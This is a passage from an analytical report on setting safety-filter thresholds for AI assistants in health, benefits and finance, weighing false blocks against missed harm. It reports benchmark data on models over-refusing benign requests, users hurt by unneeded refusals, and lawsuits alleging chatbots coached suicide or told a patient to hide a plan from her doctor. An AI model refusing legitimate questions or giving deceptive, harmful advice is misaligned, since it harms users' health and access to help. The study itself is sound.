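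The models that refused the largest number of harmful prompts also refused most of the benign ones, and hardly any model did well on both. Alibaba's Qwen-Max came closest to being an exception. It almost never refused a benign prompt, but it let through more harmful ones than the leading American models did.

These percentages are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary health questions. The prompts are in the Hard set because models refused them, which partly explains the high refusal rates. Some of the "benign" labels are also doubtful. One prompt asks for a way of "reframing dermoscopy hues" in images of the skin to support an "illusory melanocytic story", which sounds like a request to misrepresent what a mole shows. Fifteen models refused it, possibly with good reason. Zhang and colleagues also detected refusals by keyword, so a model that declined in unusual words would look more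 permissive than it is. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages themselves, since every model received the same prompts.

### Recall and false positives on financial text

A classifier can have high recall because it is good at finding harm or because it flags nearly everything. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how much these two kinds of classifier can differ. They drew up rules from official and industry policies in eight domains, including finance, where the policies cover fraud, insider trading and money laundering. For each rule, they generated texts that broke it, then rewrote those texts to keep the topic but reverse the intent. They ran 19 safety classifiers on both sets of texts.

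Their main table gives F1 and recall. Because the set pairs each harmful text with a safe counterpart, those two numbers fix the false positive rate. With equal numbers of harmful and safe texts, a recall of r and a false positive rate of f:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f), so f = 2r/F1 − 1 − r

For Meta's Llama Guard 2, which had a recall of 0.828 and an F1 of 0.646 on finance, f comes to 0.74.

| Classifier, on financial text | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
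|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 82.8% | 74% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 77.1% | 1% |
| Aegis Defensive (Nvidia) | 60.9% | Under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 60.6% | 47% |
| Bedrock Guardrails (Amazon) | 53.0% | 12% |
| Aegis Permissive (Nvidia) | 32.0% | Under 1% |

Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 2 differ by only three points in recall, but Llama Guard 2 flagged about 17 times as many of the safe texts. Those texts are designed to resemble unsafe ones, so a bank's everyday traffic would trigger far fewer false flags. However, a customer asking how to report a scam, or why a transfer set off a money-laundering check, would still be writing something much like these texts.

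Results from the two Aegis classifiers support a stricter setting. Nvidia trained one to lean towards flagging text and the other towards letting it through. On finance, the stricter one caught nearly twice as much harm with no visible rise in false flags, so a deployer using the permissive one would have good reason to switch. A stricter product can catch more harm while adding almost no false flags when the looser one is missing harm that is easy to tell apart from legitimate text.

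A stricter setting doesn't help when a classifier's categories don't cover the harm. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety had a recall of 0.0% on the same harmful financial texts. A plan to launder money may not fall into any of its four harm categories, so setting all four to their strictest level would probably add false blocks without catching the plan.

### A trade within one classifier, but not between models

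At first, the evidence on language models supported the common view that a model can refuse fewer safe requests only by becoming less safe. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models from 2023 and 2024 on harmful prompts and on safe prompts rewritten from harmful ones, a method that Zhang and colleagues later adapted to health. With few exceptions, the models that refused the most harmful prompts also refused the most safe ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones.

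Two larger or later comparisons found no such pattern. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models direct a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and 270 harmless ones with similar wording. On average, the models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of the harmful cases and refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions. The rank correlation between the two rates was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of −0.03 across 21 open models, using prompts from OR-Bench and elsewhere.

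Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as safe. Cui and colleagues measured safety by refusals of harmful prompts, so a model that was reluctant to answer anything would score high on both of their measures. The two later studies counted a reply to a harmful request as safe if it did no harm, whether or not the model refused. The studies also tested different sets of models, and Cui and colleagues had already noticed that newer models tended to over-refuse less than their predecessors. The 72-model result is weaker evidence for a health service than its size suggests, because obeying commands to a robot is quite different from answering questions about medicines.

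A classifier in effect ranks messages by score, and lowering its threshold flags the next ones on the list, whether harmful or legitimate. A single classifier may therefore be unable to catch more harm without blocking more legitimate messages. But another classifier that ranks more of the harmful messages above the legitimate ones can catch more harm and block fewer people, as Granite Guardian did compared with Llama Guard 2.

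Al Hasan and Biswas report results at both extremes on OR-Bench's prompts. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the benign requests and complied harmfully with 0.16% of the toxic ones. Airavata, a model built for Hindi, refused 40.7% of the benign requests and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones. A deployer who took Airavata's frequent refusals as a sign of safety would have chosen one of the worse models on both measures.

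The trade-off also appears among models from a single developer. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, the rank correlation between violations and over-refusals was −0.89 across the seven Claude models and −0.82 across the seven Gemini models, so versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Successive versions from one developer share much of their training, so adjusting how cautious they are may be close to moving along a single trade-off curve. But each correlation rests on only seven models, and the versions differ in more than caution.

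Nakao and Takemoto also tried a crude way of making the same models stricter, by adding sentences to the prompt that told them to be responsible and avoid harmful content. Across the 17 least safe models, violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Over-refusal barely changed for most of them, but for the small medical model MedGemma-4B it rose from 7.0% to 96.3%, so a robot attendant using it would refuse almost every harmless request.

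A deployer who cannot switch classifiers may still avoid the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms if the vendor retrains the existing classifier, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.

### Scores in the wrong order

However many false alarms are acceptable, lowering a threshold works only if harmful messages tend to score higher than legitimate ones. They don't always. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2 flagged 92% of the safe legal texts and 87% of the harmful ones (calculated as for finance), which is slightly worse than guessing.

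A more serious example comes from ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. One of its safeguards is a banner headed "Help is available", with a link to the 988 crisis line. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service within days of its launch. The study mainly examined whether the service sent patients to the right level of care, but it also recorded when the banner appeared.

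For that part, they wrote seven scenarios in which a patient reports suicidal thoughts. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added laboratory results and vital signs. The team sent every version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 versions.

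A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the message described only his symptoms and history, the banner appeared all 16 times. When it also included normal test results, the banner never appeared, even though normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer. The model seems to have detected the danger, since every reply in both versions told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The extra medical text may have diluted whatever signal triggers the banner.

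Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "paradoxically inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. The counts in the study's supplementary tables support this less firmly than the phrase suggests, because the lowest-risk patient got the banner least often. It appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 (24%) to those with active thoughts and no method, and 2 of 32 (6%) to the lowest-risk patient, who had passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up.

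All 23 replies in the middle group come from one scenario, titled "passive suicidal ideation after antidepressant failure" in the tables but counted as active. If it belongs with the passive cases, the banner appeared in 39% of replies to patients with passive thoughts and 10% of replies to patients with active ones. Seven scenarios are too few to settle which classification is right, but they do show that the banner depended on something other than the patient's risk.

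If the banner depends on a score, as a classifier's flag does, making it stricter would be a poor way to reach the patient with the pills and the normal blood tests. The threshold would have to fall below his score, and the system would then flag every message that scored higher, including possibly many from people at less risk. The extra flags would do little harm if they only triggered a banner, but they would do more if they made a filter refuse requests.

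In the news report *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT is supposed to refer users who express suicidal intent to 988, and that ChatGPT Health works in the same way. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it often did not, though they tested the service at a single point in time and warn that updates may change its behaviour. Crisis responses were also often incomplete in *Large language models for late-life depression*, where ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in 8 and ByteDance's Doubao in 4.

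### Scores with no middle

A classifier can also rank messages reasonably well overall and still give a deployer no useful way to adjust the threshold. Some newer safety classifiers write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and the score is the probability the model assigns to that verdict. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict by then, so the probability is almost always close to 0 or 1.

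Na (2026) found in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning classifier that screens text and images were at zero or one. A deployer who moved the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 would therefore change the decision on at most 0.2% of messages.

This matters most to a service that needs few false blocks. When Na limited the false positive rate to at most 1%, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its recall. The legitimate messages it wrongly flagged and most of the harmful ones had scores of almost 1, so a threshold high enough to release those legitimate messages also released most of the harmful ones.

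Na's own classifier, ResponseGuard, produces a score in a single pass, without reasoning. Its scores spread across the range and are nearly calibrated. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, which a simple rescaling reduced to 1.5. F1, the usual benchmark figure, would not have shown this difference between the classifiers. On harmful replies, ResponseGuard had an F1 of 77.3 and the reasoning classifier 76.6, while on harmful prompts the reasoning classifier led by 78.7 to 75.9. Na tested only one reasoning classifier, on one family of benchmarks, but cites earlier work that found a similar loss in other reasoning models when false positives had to be rare.

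Well-spread scores make a threshold adjustable, but a particular setting can still be unacceptable. Na also ran ResponseGuard on replies as a model wrote them, scoring the text again after every sentence and stopping the reply once the score reached the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard cut off 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. At 0.56, it still stopped 94.3% of harmful replies, so the stricter setting caught only 7 more per thousand harmful replies.

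## What a false block costs in health, benefits and finance

The third premise of the case for the strictest setting is that a wrongly blocked person loses little, which assumes that they usually find the same answer elsewhere a minute later. This is probably true for many messages, but the legitimate messages that filters flag tend to resemble harmful ones, so the people they block are more likely to be asking about an overdose or a stolen card than about opening hours.

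### What decides the size of the loss

Suppose a filter blocks a question from a man who took his evening tablets twice. A double dose is harmless with some medicines but needs treatment within hours with others, and he asked because he doesn't know which kind he took. Someone who asks how to challenge a benefits decision may have weeks to do it, so a day's delay would do them little harm unless they asked on the last day.

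His loss also depends on what other help he can reach. If he knows of a nurse line that answers at night, he loses five minutes. If the pharmacy is shut and the nearest emergency department is an hour away, he may decide to wait and see.

Someone who asks an insurer a question will look elsewhere for an answer sooner if he knows that a filter blocked the question. A vague apology could leave him thinking that the insurer has no information on the subject, or that he asked something improper.

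An appeal might correct a false block. When an office stops someone's benefit, it usually has to send a letter and allow a challenge. Few filters offer a similar process, and an appeal that took a day would not help a user who needs an answer sooner.

His remaining option is to reword the question and try again. This works when an unlucky phrase caused the flag, but less well when the subject did, because he can't ask about his tablets without mentioning them. Rewording is also harder for people who struggle to write, and it can look like evasion to an operator that counts flags per user.

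In rough terms:

expected loss = (chance of never getting an answer × harm of having none) + cost of getting it elsewhere, delay included

The premise is that both terms are small. Estimating them is a separate task, but there is some evidence about when this assumption is reasonable.

### Refusals in mental health conversations

The closest study of how refusals affect people is *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Its August 2025 survey covered 53 people in the United States. Of these, 32 used language models for mental health support, and 21 worked in mental health, mostly as therapists, psychologists or psychiatrists. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

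Everyone then rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, but individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations of 1.92 and 1.70 points. Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for the effect in the first few hours, which is slightly harmful, and 4.07 for the long-term effect, which is about neutral. The examples came from news reports and Reddit posts, where people mostly describe bad experiences, so a typical refusal may be milder than these.

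The team also interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Some of the users' stories describe clear false blocks. One man told the model that a single drink now tired him more than several had when he was young, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user, who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer, was told "I can't break curses for you." Others spoke of shame, or of losing a friend. One later accepted that the model was only being cautious, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

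The user who compared a refusal to losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help. He lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A disabled user saw the same kind of referral differently. She avoided the 988 crisis line because a call can bring police to the door for a welfare check, and said that without ChatGPT she would be "more alone and more sad". A third person switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and got some guidance there.

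The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care because they thought a model's replies were too unpredictable in a crisis, but they also saw a risk in referral. One said that giving someone only a crisis number could feel as though the AI was "hanging up on them", and another expected a person who already felt hopeless to take a refusal as confirmation of that feeling.

One experienced user preferred blunt refusals to ones disguised as gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell from a blunt refusal that something she had written had triggered the system.

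Tang and colleagues' sample is small, self-selected and American, and it covers refusals by models as well as by filters. They recorded how people felt about refusals and what they remembered doing next, but did not measure whether anyone's health got worse.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani and Nguyen, 2025) shows why "ask someone else" can be poor advice. It collected 53 accounts from people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone they knew. The alternatives that a blocked user is expected to turn to had already failed them. The 16 mental health experts in the same study considered human contact essential in a crisis, so they would not have wanted a chatbot to replace it.

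A referral also helps only if the person follows it up. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. The paper also reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026, in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help.

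All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in the first reply, and 72.6% of first replies also asked whether the user was safe. So a filter that refuses such a message and shows a crisis number only repeats advice the model would have given, and usually prevents it from asking about the user's safety. However, of 8,818 later replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping them. The tests also left out the extra instructions and safety layers that a consumer app may add.

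*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal mid-conversation can raise the risk of physical harm by isolating someone in severe distress. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and offers no measurements.

### GOV.UK Chat and the questions it does not answer

Britain's Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from the government's published guidance. According to *DSIT*, the service's public transparency record for the tool, the first of several checks searches each question for anything that looks like a phone number, email address or card number. If the system finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.

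A claimant who pastes in a letter with a helpline number at the bottom would presumably trip this check, but they would know why and could delete the number and ask again. This is close to the low-harm false block assumed in the premise.

The later checks use language models and involve more judgement. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a router that separates questions from greetings and requests for advice, a guardrail that blocks inappropriate questions, and a second guardrail that checks each answer before the user sees it. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant can give a partial answer, which will be better than none for most people.

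More than 10,000 people asked over 26,000 questions in two public pilots. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the details:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |

The assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so about one in eight gets no answer. The unanswered share includes any questions the guardrails stopped as well as those the assistant couldn't answer confidently from the guidance, so it is not a false-block rate. In the website pilot, some users got no answer because of how they phrased their questions, so the team let the assistant ask what they meant, which burdens users much less than a refusal.

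The service also counted 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate reply, 1.9% of all questions, and reports that its guardrails stopped every one. It doesn't report how many legitimate questions the guardrails stopped, so they could have been very precise or could also have turned away thousands of ordinary claimants.

The transparency record states, under "appeals and review", that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. That seems legally right, because a person whose question the assistant declines keeps every entitlement and can still search GOV.UK or phone a department. But someone who gives up at that point and never claims ends up with the same income as someone whose claim was refused, and has no letter to appeal against.

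That may happen more often with benefits than with most services. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, cite research in which about half of the people eligible for American food assistance believed they were not, and 27% of likely eligible people who had not applied mentioned stigma. They also interviewed ten applicants, all of whom had been rejected at least once. Hostile caseworkers had made some of them feel like criminals, and participants hoped an AI system would let them ask questions without feeling watched. A refusal that hints at wrongdoing would remove that advantage.

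### When the alternative is a telephone queue

Some users of GOV.UK Chat said it saved them a call to a government department. Having to call is a greater burden when nobody answers. For a time, most callers to Missouri's food assistance programme gave up before reaching anyone.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million Americans a month buy food. Applicants must complete an interview within 30 days, and in Missouri they had to phone a call centre to get one. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) analyses records from four of the state's call centres, covering September 2021 to December 2023. The records were disclosed in a lawsuit, *Holmes v. Knodell*.

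Callers abandoned 54.5% of calls. Those who got through typically waited 118 minutes at the worst of the four centres, 88 minutes at another, and under five minutes at the two quieter ones, so the delay from following the same advice depended heavily on which number a person rang. One plaintiff dialled ten times in three days. Nearly half of the state's denials were procedural, meaning the applicant had missed a step such as the interview rather than failed the eligibility rules. The judge found that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

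People who needed food money and hung up soon called back. Erlang-A, the standard formula for staffing a call centre, assumes that callers who hang up never call again. Daw and colleagues built a model that includes these repeat calls. It adds calls from new applicants to three kinds of return call: those from callers who hung up and tried again, callers who had to supply more documents, and recipients renewing their benefits. The worst centre received about 2,930 calls a day, of which the model attributes only about 620 to new applicants.

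The difference matters for anyone who plans to send blocked users to the telephone. That centre had 52 staff answering calls. To bring the average wait below a minute, it would need 125 according to the standard formula and 194 according to the model that includes repeat calls.

False blocks would add calls to such a queue. As a rough calculation, suppose a benefits office's assistant wrongly blocks 19,990 messages, as in the running example, and a tenth of them lead to a phone call. If each attempt has a 45.5% chance of reaching someone and callers keep trying until they get through, they will make an average of 2.2 calls each, or about 4,400 in all. The extra calls would lengthen the wait and lower everyone's chance of getting through, including people who never used the assistant. A chatbot that handles simple questions can shorten a queue, but false blocks offset some of that reduction.

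None of the callers in the Missouri data had come from a chatbot, and the state's call centres were unusually bad, though not unique. Daw and colleagues also describe a test in which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office called the Social Security Administration every hour. Only half of the calls reached a person, and waits were as long as 100 minutes.

### Customers without a human at the bank

Banks were using customer service chatbots years before language models could do the job well. In its 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. All ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Customers complained of "doom loops", in which the chatbot repeated unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach a person. The Bureau also warned that a chatbot might fail to recognise when a customer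 was disputing a transaction, and such a dispute triggers legal duties for the bank.

Most of those chatbots followed scripts, and today's assistants understand complaints far better. But a filter in front of a good assistant can recreate the old problem, because reports of fraud contain many words associated with committing it. The resulting delay can cost the customer money. Under US rules, a customer who loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. After that the limit rises to $500, and a customer who leaves fraudulent transfers on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose everything taken later. Someone who is refused and waits until after the weekend to try again could miss the two-day deadline.

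More recent cases show that customers may have little human support when a chatbot can't help them. In January 2025 the Bureau ordered Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, to pay up to $120 million to customers and a $55 million penalty for weak fraud protection and poor support. For years, people who called the number on their Cash App card had reached a recording that sent them back to the app. In Australia, Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision the next month and conceded that its assessment had been inadequate. The staff union said call volumes had been rising and team leaders were having to answer the phones.

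These cases concern customer service, and neither involved a safety classifier. No public data seems to exist on how often such classifiers block bank customers.

### A refused answer is not an accusation

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated fraud detection system called MiDAS, which accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. When the state reviewed some 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human involvement, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The agency had demanded that people repay their benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and had seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

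In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, often because of a small error on a form. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A wrongful accusation creates a debt and stays in force until somebody overturns it, whereas a refused answer leaves the person's legal position unchanged. A refusal does harm when it leads someone not to act, for example not to claim a benefit, report a theft or go to hospital. It would be wrong to use figures from Michigan or the Netherlands to estimate the harm from a false block, and most false blocks do far less harm than those cases.

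The precedents are more useful where flags count against the person, as they would if a bank froze the accounts of customers whose messages reached the threshold. Bank of America did something similar with a fraud filter on prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits. In 2022 two federal regulators fined it $225 million in total, partly because the filter had frozen the accounts of innocent people, who then struggled to get them unfrozen.

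### What a miss can cost

The case for strict thresholds rests on harms that are sometimes irreversible. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. In November, lawyers filed seven more cases on behalf of survivors of delusions and the families of people who died by suicide, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that by December Character Technologies also faced several wrongful death suits, and that a new case was the first to link a chatbot to a homicide.

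Some of the 2026 lawsuits involve more ordinary medical questions. KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, who had blood clots in his lungs, says ChatGPT played down his symptoms and persuaded him that going to hospital was unnecessary and might even kill him. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. In *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), גואטה (2026) reports for the Israeli news site ynet that the parents of a 31-year-old engineer from Seattle say she died after following a ChatGPT plan to stop her epilepsy medicine. The chatbot allegedly told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue it even when she had seizures.

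Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice.

OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. In reply to Winters, it said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that blaming chatbots for all of a person's medical decisions is an oversimplification. But if even a few of the claims are true, a health assistant's operator has good reason to fear a miss more than a false block.

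It is less clear whether a stricter threshold would have prevented these harms. Winters described his symptoms and asked for advice, which is what a health assistant is for. The alleged fault was in the answer, and a filter built to detect self-harm or violence is not designed to flag bad advice about chest symptoms. In the Raine case, according to the family's complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and no safeguard ended the conversations. A stricter threshold would have added more flags to the hundreds already raised.

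The Winters case also weakens the argument against strictness, because Winters might have gone to hospital sooner if ChatGPT had refused to discuss his symptoms. A person is better off without a bad enough answer, so the loss from a false block rises with the quality of the assistant. GOV.UK Chat's answers met its assessors' standard for accuracy 90% of the time, so blocking one of its users usually takes away a useful answer. Heavy blocking could be reasonable for a weak assistant that answers medical questions, but it would be more honest not to offer the assistant for such questions.

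### Why operators notice misses first

A miss that causes serious harm leaves a transcript that a family can read and a lawyer can quote, and the company that wrote the software is easy to identify. A false block leaves only a log entry identical to the one for a correct block. If the man with the tablets waits too long and ends up in intensive care, the hospital has no reason to ask about his insurer's chatbot, and he may not think to mention it.

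False blocks are easier to find in the logs than misses. At the strict setting in the running example, nearly all the flags are false blocks, so an operator who read a hundred of them would find plenty. The few misses are scattered among almost a million unflagged messages. But operators hear about misses through their consequences. They overlook false blocks mainly because they seldom read the flags, and many count every block as a success.

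The law also encourages companies to err towards blocking. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard responses that are easy to defend in court, whether or not they suit the person. Companies have no comparable duty to show that their refusals were necessary. The Missouri applicants could sue because they had a right to an interview and could document their calls, but someone an assistant turns away has usually lost nothing that a court would recognise.

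No published study appears to follow people after a safety filter wrongly refuses them and record whether they find an answer, how long it takes and what happens in the meantime. The average loss from a false block is therefore unknown in all three fields. The share of blocked people who give up is also unknown, but an operator could estimate it from its own logs by counting how many users send nothing further after a refusal.

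## Turning costs into a threshold and choosing what a flag does

The fourth premise in the case for the strictest setting is that misses are so much worse than false blocks that preventing them justifies the extra false blocks. On the health service's million messages, moving from the moderate to the strict setting prevents 75 misses and adds 17,991 false blocks. Few people would deny that a miss is usually the worse error, and a simple rule gives how many times worse it must be to justify the move.

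### The cost rule

Suppose a message has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it does damage only if the message is legitimate, so the expected cost of a block is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false block. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking costs less when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

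*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two predictions. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false block. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the filter should act when the probability of harm exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. At a ratio of 100 the threshold is about 1%, and at 1,000 about 0.1%.

The rule supports part of the case for strictness. At a ratio of 100, a filter should block a message that is 98% likely to be legitimate. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely genuine.

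Elkan notes that costs can be measured in units other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as both costs use the same unit and the same baseline. The cost of a miss is how much worse the outcome is when a harmful message gets through than when the filter blocks it. If a refusal would leave a suicidal person no safer, a miss costs almost nothing by this measure, however terrible the outcome. In Elkan's framework, if acting on a harmful case does no better than ignoring it, the best policy is never to act.

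The ratio also varies from message to message. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. An assistant's filter likewise has no single correct threshold, because missing a request for a lethal dose could do far more harm than missing an insult. Most vendors offer a separate setting for each category, so a deployer can be strict about one and relaxed about another.

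### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule uses the probability that a message is harmful, which may differ from the classifier's score. If only one in 10,000 messages scored 0.01 is harmful, a deployer who sets the threshold at 0.01 because of a cost ratio of 100 will block far too many messages.

The usual measure of this problem is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured it for nine safety classifiers on 12 public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for replies, and they regard anything above 10% as poor. Most of the classifiers were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On prompts designed to get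 past safeguards, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

Newer classifiers are only somewhat better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports average errors from 8.8% to 25.8% across 13 models, and the model it introduces had the lowest. The largest version of Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 at ranking harmful text above harmless text, yet its average error was 13.8%. On harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, its error was 23.5%.

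These averages cover the whole range of scores, so they don't show the error near 1%, where a ratio of 100 would put the threshold. But ratios of 100 and 1,000 give thresholds less than one percentage point apart, and typical errors are ten times larger than that. A deployer therefore can't expect a score cutoff of 0.01 to match the threshold the rule calls for.

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its test data still gives the wrong probabilities on a service where harm is rarer. Elkan proves a formula for correcting them. It is simplest in odds, where it divides the classifier's odds by the odds of harm in the test data and multiplies the result by the odds of harm on the service. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. At the running example's base rate of 0.05%, the same score means odds of about 1 to 222, or a probability of 0.45%.

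| A miss compared with a false block | Block when the probability of harm exceeds | Equivalent score, if calibrated on half-harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% | 0.995 |
| 100 times as bad | 0.99% | 0.952 |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.10% | 0.667 |

On this classifier, a threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a miss were 1,999 times as bad as a false block. That threshold is extremely strict on a service with very little harm, although it looks neutral and is the standard in *Safety Reconstructed* and many other published tests. The correction assumes that harmful and legitimate messages on the service each resemble their counterparts in the test set and differ only in their proportions, which is seldom quite true.

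Deployers with access to the raw scores can correct some of the error. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples, which moves overconfident scores towards the middle without changing their order. Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The deployer gives the classifier a meaningless input such as "N/A", checks which verdict it favours, and corrects the other scores for that bias. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration more useful for classifying prompts and temperature scaling more useful for classifying replies.

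A deployer can still choose a threshold when the model's scores are not calibrated. If a model ranks cases correctly but gives them the wrong probabilities, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. A deployer can also compare whole settings by the errors they make, which requires an estimate of each setting's recall and false positive rate but no calibrated score.

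### A miss 240 times as bad

If a miss is k times as bad as a false block, the total harm in the running example, measured in false blocks, is 1,999 + 100k at the moderate setting and 19,990 + 25k at the strict one. The strict setting is better only if k is more than 17,991 / 75, or about 240.

The same arithmetic works for two more extreme choices, having no filter and blocking every message.

| Choice | Cheapest when a miss is this many times as bad as a false block |
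|---|---|
| No filter | Less than 5 |
| Moderate setting | 5 to 240 |
| Strict setting | 240 to about 39,000 |
| Block every message | More than about 39,000 |

Comparing the strict setting with no filter would give a break-even ratio of only 42. Someone who made only that comparison, and thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false block, would choose the strict setting even though the moderate one was better.

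A miss is a message that gets past the filter, and it doesn't always lead to a death. If it did, 240 would be far too low. Blocking the message would usually prevent a death only if the model would have given a harmful answer, the person would have acted on it, and a refusal would have stopped them. Suppose one miss in 1,000 leads to a death that a block would have prevented. The strict setting then prevents 0.075 deaths per million messages compared with the moderate one. It would cause as many if one in 240,000 of its extra false blocks led to a death, perhaps because someone who had taken a double dose waited at home instead of going to hospital.

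Nobody has measured either rate. The premise requires the average miss to be at least 240 times as bad as the average false block, so one terrible miss is not enough to establish it. It may well be true for the gravest harms, but it is probably false for a filter that mostly catches rude language.

### When people disagree about the ratio

Any threshold weighs suicides against unanswered questions about prescriptions, even if nobody has thought about it. An office that leaves its filter on the moderate setting is acting as if a miss were less than 240 times as bad as a false block. Many people will object that nobody can make this comparison, and they have a point, since the two harms fall on different people and mostly differ in kind, although a false block can also keep someone from urgent care. But someone who believes that no number of false blocks could ever justify a miss should prefer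 to block every message, which means closing the assistant. Hardly anyone who makes the objection wants that, so they do accept some tradeoff.
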